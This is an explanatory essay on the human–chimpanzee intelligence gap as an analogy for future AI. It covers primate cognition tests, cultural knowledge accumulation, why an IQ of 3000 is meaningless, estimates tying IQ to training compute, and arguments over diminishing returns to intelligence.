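In the chimpanzee argument, the gap in power between humans and chimpanzees results from the gap between individual brains. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) compared individuals directly by giving the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half, most of whom had had little or no schooling that could give them an advantage. The physical tests covered space, quantities and causes. In one, participants had to pick the cup that hid a reward after the cups had been moved. The social tests covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and understanding what someone else was trying to do.

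| Group | Physical tests correct | Social tests correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

No group came close to full marks on the physical tests, so a ceiling cannot explain why children and chimpanzees scored the same. A child's brain at that age is more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, but this brought no advantage on these tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people's distinctive early ability is learning from others, which later lets them acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge.

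Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the social part of the comparison was unfair. The children were tested by a member of their own species with a parent present, while the apes were tested by a human. Apes might do better with a familiar partner of their own species. This could shrink the social gap, but the equal scores on the physical tasks would still need explaining.

Other tests do find a gap in learning without help from others. In an experiment from the 1960s, subjects had to work out that the odd object in each set was the right one. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760 and the best human group 138. By this measure, chimpanzees are closer to monkeys than to children, and children are closer to chimpanzees than to the best human group. But the human groups differed in age and education, so part of the gap between the children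 and the best group comes from growing up.

### Culture and numbers

A simple model shows how better learning from others could matter far more than better problem-solving. Suppose that each generation discovers an amount a of new knowledge and retains a fraction f of what its parents knew. The stock of knowledge grows until the losses equal the discoveries, which happens at

a ÷ (1 − f).

A species that retains half of its knowledge levels off at 2a, while one that retains 99% levels off at 100a. The second species ends up with 50 times as much knowledge, although its members are no more inventive. If a species loses nothing, its knowledge never stops growing. So a threshold like the one in the nuclear example can depend on how well individuals pass on knowledge, rather than on how well each one thinks.

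The number of individuals matters too. There are more than eight billion people and perhaps 300,000 wild chimpanzees, so even with equal inventiveness people would have more than 25,000 times as many chances to discover something. Human brains have changed little in the last 100,000 years, but for most of that time people lived as hunters and gatherers and could no more reach the moon than chimpanzees could. Human achievements have since grown enormously relative to those of chimpanzees, even though the difference in ability between individuals of the two species has stayed about the same.

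Magnus Vinding rejects the chimpanzee analogy in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020). He argues that the difference in understanding and technology between modern humans and chimpanzees is, in an important sense, a step from zero to one, which nobody can take again. People have symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology, and chimpanzees have neither to any comparable degree. An AI system could use both better than people do, but it could not be the first to acquire them.

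But culture cannot be the whole explanation. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, surrounded by language and tools, and none learned to talk or build machines. The capacity to absorb a culture is a property of the individual brain, and chimpanzees have much less of it than humans do. So the experiment with toddlers changes which individual ability we think matters, but a gap in that ability remains.

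The same reasoning also suggests that AI could gain the most from exact copying and large numbers. A language model absorbs a large part of human culture during training. Its developers can then copy the trained model exactly, so f is close to 1, and run as many copies as their computers allow. One reply to the forum question *Why do people think humans are stupid* describes an AI that is good at many fields at once and works on many tasks in parallel. No person can do this, however gifted. AI's advantage in copying and numbers may not be a step from zero to one in Vinding's sense, but a similar advantage was a large part of what separated modern people from chimpanzees.

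### What an IQ of 3000 would mean

Whether the gap between a chimpanzee and a person is larger than the gap between two people depends on the scale. The encephalization quotient compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. Alexander gives it as 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The difference between humans and chimpanzees is therefore larger than the difference between chimpanzees and mice (5 against 2), but the ratio is smaller (3 against 5). He also cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500. The smallest brain in the sample was therefore 550 to 775 cubic centimetres larger than a chimpanzee's, which Alexander treats as roughly equal to the range of 450 among the men. In ratios, the largest of the men's brains was 1.4 times the size of the smallest,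 and the smallest was 2.1 to 3.8 times the size of a chimpanzee's.

IQ does not solve this problem, because IQ scores are rankings fitted to a bell curve. Psychologists give a test to a large sample, rank the results, and assign scores that follow a normal curve with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15. Someone who does better than 84% of people gets 115, and someone who does better than 97.7% gets 130. The test's designers chose the normal shape, so it is not evidence that ability itself is normally distributed. An IQ of 150 also does not mean 50% more of anything than an IQ of 100.

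An IQ score therefore has meaning only if there are people to rank. We would expect the highest IQ among eight billion people to be about 196. A score of 3000 is 193 SD above the mean. A normal curve puts about one person in 10⁸¹¹⁹ there, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Someone who predicts that a future AI system will have an IQ of 3000 is predicting only that it will be better than everyone, not how much better.

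Some very high estimates of possible intelligence come from adding up the effects of genes. The physicist Stephen Hsu has calculated that genetic engineering could in theory produce people 100 SD above the average. In a simple version of the reasoning, 10,000 genetic variants each raise ability by the same amount, and each person has a 50% chance of carrying each one. The average person then has 5,000 of them, with an SD of 50, so someone with all 10,000 would be 100 SD above average. Alexander compares the idea to a food supplement that makes people grow to five light years tall. The calculation assumes that the effects keep adding up in combinations that have never existed.

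Another difficulty is that minds need not fall on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that we should not infer broad abilities from an AI system's high IQ score, or rule them out because it makes an obvious mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* that intelligence is not a single quantity, but reply that this did not prevent people from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a large gap is impossible, but without a common scale, "as far above us as we are above chimpanzees" does not specify a distance.

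### Tying IQ to computing power

One attempt to extend IQ beyond people measures ability by the difficulty of questions rather than by rank among people, much as Epoch's capabilities index does. People's chance of answering a typical test question correctly rises from 10% to 90% as IQ increases by about 50 points. AI models' scores on a typical benchmark rise from 10% to 90% as effective compute (the amount of calculation in a model's training, adjusted for better methods) grows about tenfold. If these two increases represent the same gain in ability, each tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points.

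IQ would then rise much more slowly than talk of an IQ of 3000 suggests. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, which would add 50 IQ points a year. Going from 100 to 1000 would take 18 tenfold increases, and going to 3000 would take 58, far more than any computer built from the whole solar system could supply.

All of this depends on the exchange rate, which is little more than a guess. Its estimated range is 25 to 100 points for each tenfold increase. On an IQ test kept off the internet so that models could not have seen the answers in training, their scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026, only 15 to 20 points a year.

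| IQ points per tenfold increase in compute | Increase in compute needed to go from IQ 100 to 1000 |
|---|---|
| 15 | 10⁶⁰ |
| 25 | 10³⁶ |
| 50 | 10¹⁸ |
| 100 | 10⁹ |

The two climbs may also measure different things. A benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, so its score rises more gradually than the chance of solving any one of them. Models have a different pattern of strengths from people, so a test designed for people measures models poorly. No person can calibrate the questions needed above 200, so that part of the scale would rest entirely on comparisons between AI systems. The relation also fails for human brains, since two people 50 points apart do not differ tenfold in how much their brains compute. The evidence supports only the modest claim that, on scales of this kind, equal gains in ability have so far required multiplying the compute by a similar factor each time.

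### Do the returns to intelligence diminish?

That pattern is one version of the idea that intelligence has diminishing returns. The forum question *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be "Easy"?* predicts that each further improvement beyond the human level will be much harder than the last, and expresses bafflement that others don't expect this. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the neuroscientist Vijay Balasubramanian says that adding brain cells very likely brings less and less benefit. The brain makes up 2% of a person's weight but uses 20% of the body's resting energy. Communication accounts for 80% of the energy used in the human cortex, and the longer connections in a larger brain would use even more energy.

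The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Asia Times, argues that intelligence has an upper bound because it is a conversion ratio. In his view, a more intelligent system turns the same experience into more skill, but no system can extract more than the experience contains. He compares improving intelligence to "making the ball rounder", which can't go much further once the ball is nearly round. But he adds that people have not quite reached the bound, and that machines will have other advantages, such as greater speed.

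The usual reply is that human brains stopped growing for reasons that do not apply to machines. One answer to the forum question lists the width of the birth canal, the supply of calories and competition with other organs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre can draw hundreds of millions. Energy and communication also limit machines, but their owners can give them far more resources than evolution could give a brain. The human level is therefore unlikely to be the point where more intelligence stops being worth the resources it requires, although the returns could still fall soon after it.

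Whether returns to compute diminish depends on what one counts as the return. Suppose that ability rises by one unit each time compute grows tenfold. Each unit then takes ten times as much compute as the one before, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. But if each unit also makes a system ten times as productive, output rises in proportion to compute and returns do not diminish. If the task has a ceiling, the same unit of ability may add almost nothing. Marion Tinsley, for example, played checkers so close to perfectly that even an unlimited mind could have done little better.

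The gap between people and chimpanzees shows that animals with similar brains can differ enormously in what they achieve, and nothing known about brains places a limit just above Einstein. But the size of the gap varies from task to task. People can build rockets and chimpanzees can't, yet people are no better than chimpanzees at guessing coin tosses. Even if we knew that AI would surpass people by as much as people surpass chimpanzees, we would still have to find out whether medicine, war and weather forecasting are each more like building rockets or guessing coin tosses.
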